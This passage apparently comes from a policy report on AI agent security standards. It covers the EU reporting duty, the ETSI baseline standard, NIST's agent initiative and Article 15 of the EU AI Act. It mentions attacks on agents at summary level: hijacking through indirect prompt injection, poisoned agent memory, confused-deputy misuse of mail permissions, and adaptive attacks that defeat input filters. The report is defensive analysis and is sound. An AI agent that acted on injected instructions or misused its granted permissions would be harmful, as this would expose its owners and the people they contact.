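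Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, argues that manufacturers' new duty to report vulnerabilities doesn't match the changing risks. OWASP moved excessive agency, meaning more access or independence than a system needs, from sixth to third in its 2026 list of risks for language models. An owner who grants an agent too much access creates a serious risk, but the product may contain no vulnerability for its manufacturer to report.

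The reports go to the authorities, so researchers won't automatically see them either. The European Commission says that in exceptional cases a national team may delay sharing a report even with teams in other countries. Secrecy is sensible while a flaw has no fix, but whether the scheme also improves knowledge depends on what ENISA later publishes. Totals by product type would be a start. For agents, ENISA would also need to record whether an attack used stored state, which the Act doesn't specifically require reports to include. In early October the reporting duty was less than four weeks old, too new to judge its effect fairly.

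### From a British code to a European standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned it into a technical specification within three months. ETSI (2025) describes 13 principles, divided into 72 trackable provisions, that cover a system from design to disposal. In December ETSI followed with a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies approved it by vote, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*.

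Approval shows that those bodies agree on the requirements, but not that the requirements work. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the UK code and to guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. The 2024 draft of the code mostly cited guidance from organisations such as NIST, OWASP and Google as sources for its principles. This matches Garraghan's finding that publications repeat one another's advice and few of them test it. Experimental evidence for most requirements has to come from elsewhere, and some of it is newer than the requirement. Three examples show how much the evidence varies.

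*Limiting permissions to what the system needs* has good support. In Costa and colleagues' tests, removing unneeded tools at the start of a task stopped most attacks. The idea is much older than AI agents, and Hardy's compiler shows what happens without it. It can't prevent misuse of permissions the agent does need, such as permission to send mail.

The evidence for requiring organisations to be able to restore a known good state is mixed. Protected backups worked in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the experimenters knew which copy was clean, but Wu and colleagues showed that restoring a genuine checkpoint can create a security hole. An organisation could formally meet the requirement by keeping backups, even if it had no way to identify the last clean one.

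After consulting on the draft, the government added a principle that data and configuration should be deleted securely when a system is retired. No experiment described in this report tests this principle on an agent, and Lancaster University's review for the same department listed disposal among the gaps in research. The requirement is still sensible, because an access token that nobody needs can only do harm. Researchers still need to test whether deleting an agent's files is enough, or whether its tokens and scheduled tasks survive on other services.

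### NIST's work on agents and the EU AI Act

The ETSI standard covers AI systems in general, but NIST has also worked specifically on agents. In January 2025 its AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, published work on testing agents for hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection. In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) lists interoperability, identity and security as the initiative's concerns. Identity is directly relevant to the confused deputy problem. If the home agent had an identity separate from its owner's, the mail provider could let the owner write to anyone while restricting the agent to known contacts.

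According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative prioritises industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In January, a month before the launch, CAISI asked companies and researchers for evidence on how to secure agents. Collecting evidence before writing requirements is the right order, though the companies that answer are likely to describe their products favourably. At its launch, the initiative promised research and guidance in the following months but no finished standard.

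Unlike a voluntary standard, Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance. It lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't list prompt injection or poisoned agent memory, although its general wording could cover them. Some of the tests needed to check compliance don't exist yet, and the article directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

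These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Even then, Article 15 will not cover many always-on systems. A personal agent that sorts mail is not normally high-risk, and vehicles and civil drones come under separate legislation that has to take the Act's requirements into account later. Developers also cannot assume that following the ETSI standard will satisfy Article 15, because the catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports.

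### Whether to wait for better evidence

A standard written too early can preserve weak practice. Suppose a 2024 standard had required every agent to have an input filter with a good benchmark score. Several filters would have passed and later failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks. By then, suppliers would have built the filters into their products and customers would have written them into contracts. Voluntary standards can have this effect too. The law firm Pillsbury thinks NIST's work on agents may influence procurement, checks on suppliers and what regulators expect.

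Commercial interests add to the concern, because people who sell testing have a reason to prefer rules that require it, whether or not the available tests are good. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends more security standards and protocols for auditing AI companies. According to its disclosure statement, several contributors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, and another co-founded a company that makes oversight tools for agents. The disclosure is commendable, and the recommendations may still be right.

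Delaying a baseline standard also carries risks. Censys and others found thousands of agents exposed online within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. Most of these installations ran old code, and OpenClaw accepted one-letter passwords. A baseline could prohibit such passwords without new research on language models. It also gives buyers security requirements to ask for and helps small developers decide where to start.

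The UK has already taken this route with connected devices. In 2016, the Mirai malware used factory passwords to take over cameras and attack other systems with them. A British code of practice followed in 2018, then an ETSI standard, and since April 2024 a law has banned universal default passwords. The ban was easy to justify because Mirai had exploited the weakness it removes. It still took more than seven years to take effect, and people kept buying devices with such passwords in the meantime.

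The case for setting standards now is strong for ordinary weaknesses, because the evidence for logins, updates and narrow permissions is long-standing and doesn't depend on which model an agent uses. The objection to early standards is stronger for requirements that specify particular AI defences, since a good result can be obsolete within a year. A standard could instead require developers to publish how they tested a defence, including the model version, the number of attempts and whether the attacker knew the design. These details would remain useful after the defence had failed and would provide some of the missing data. ETSI's provisions are probably broad enough to allow such tests, but that breadth could also let a developer comply by using a fixed set of old attacks.
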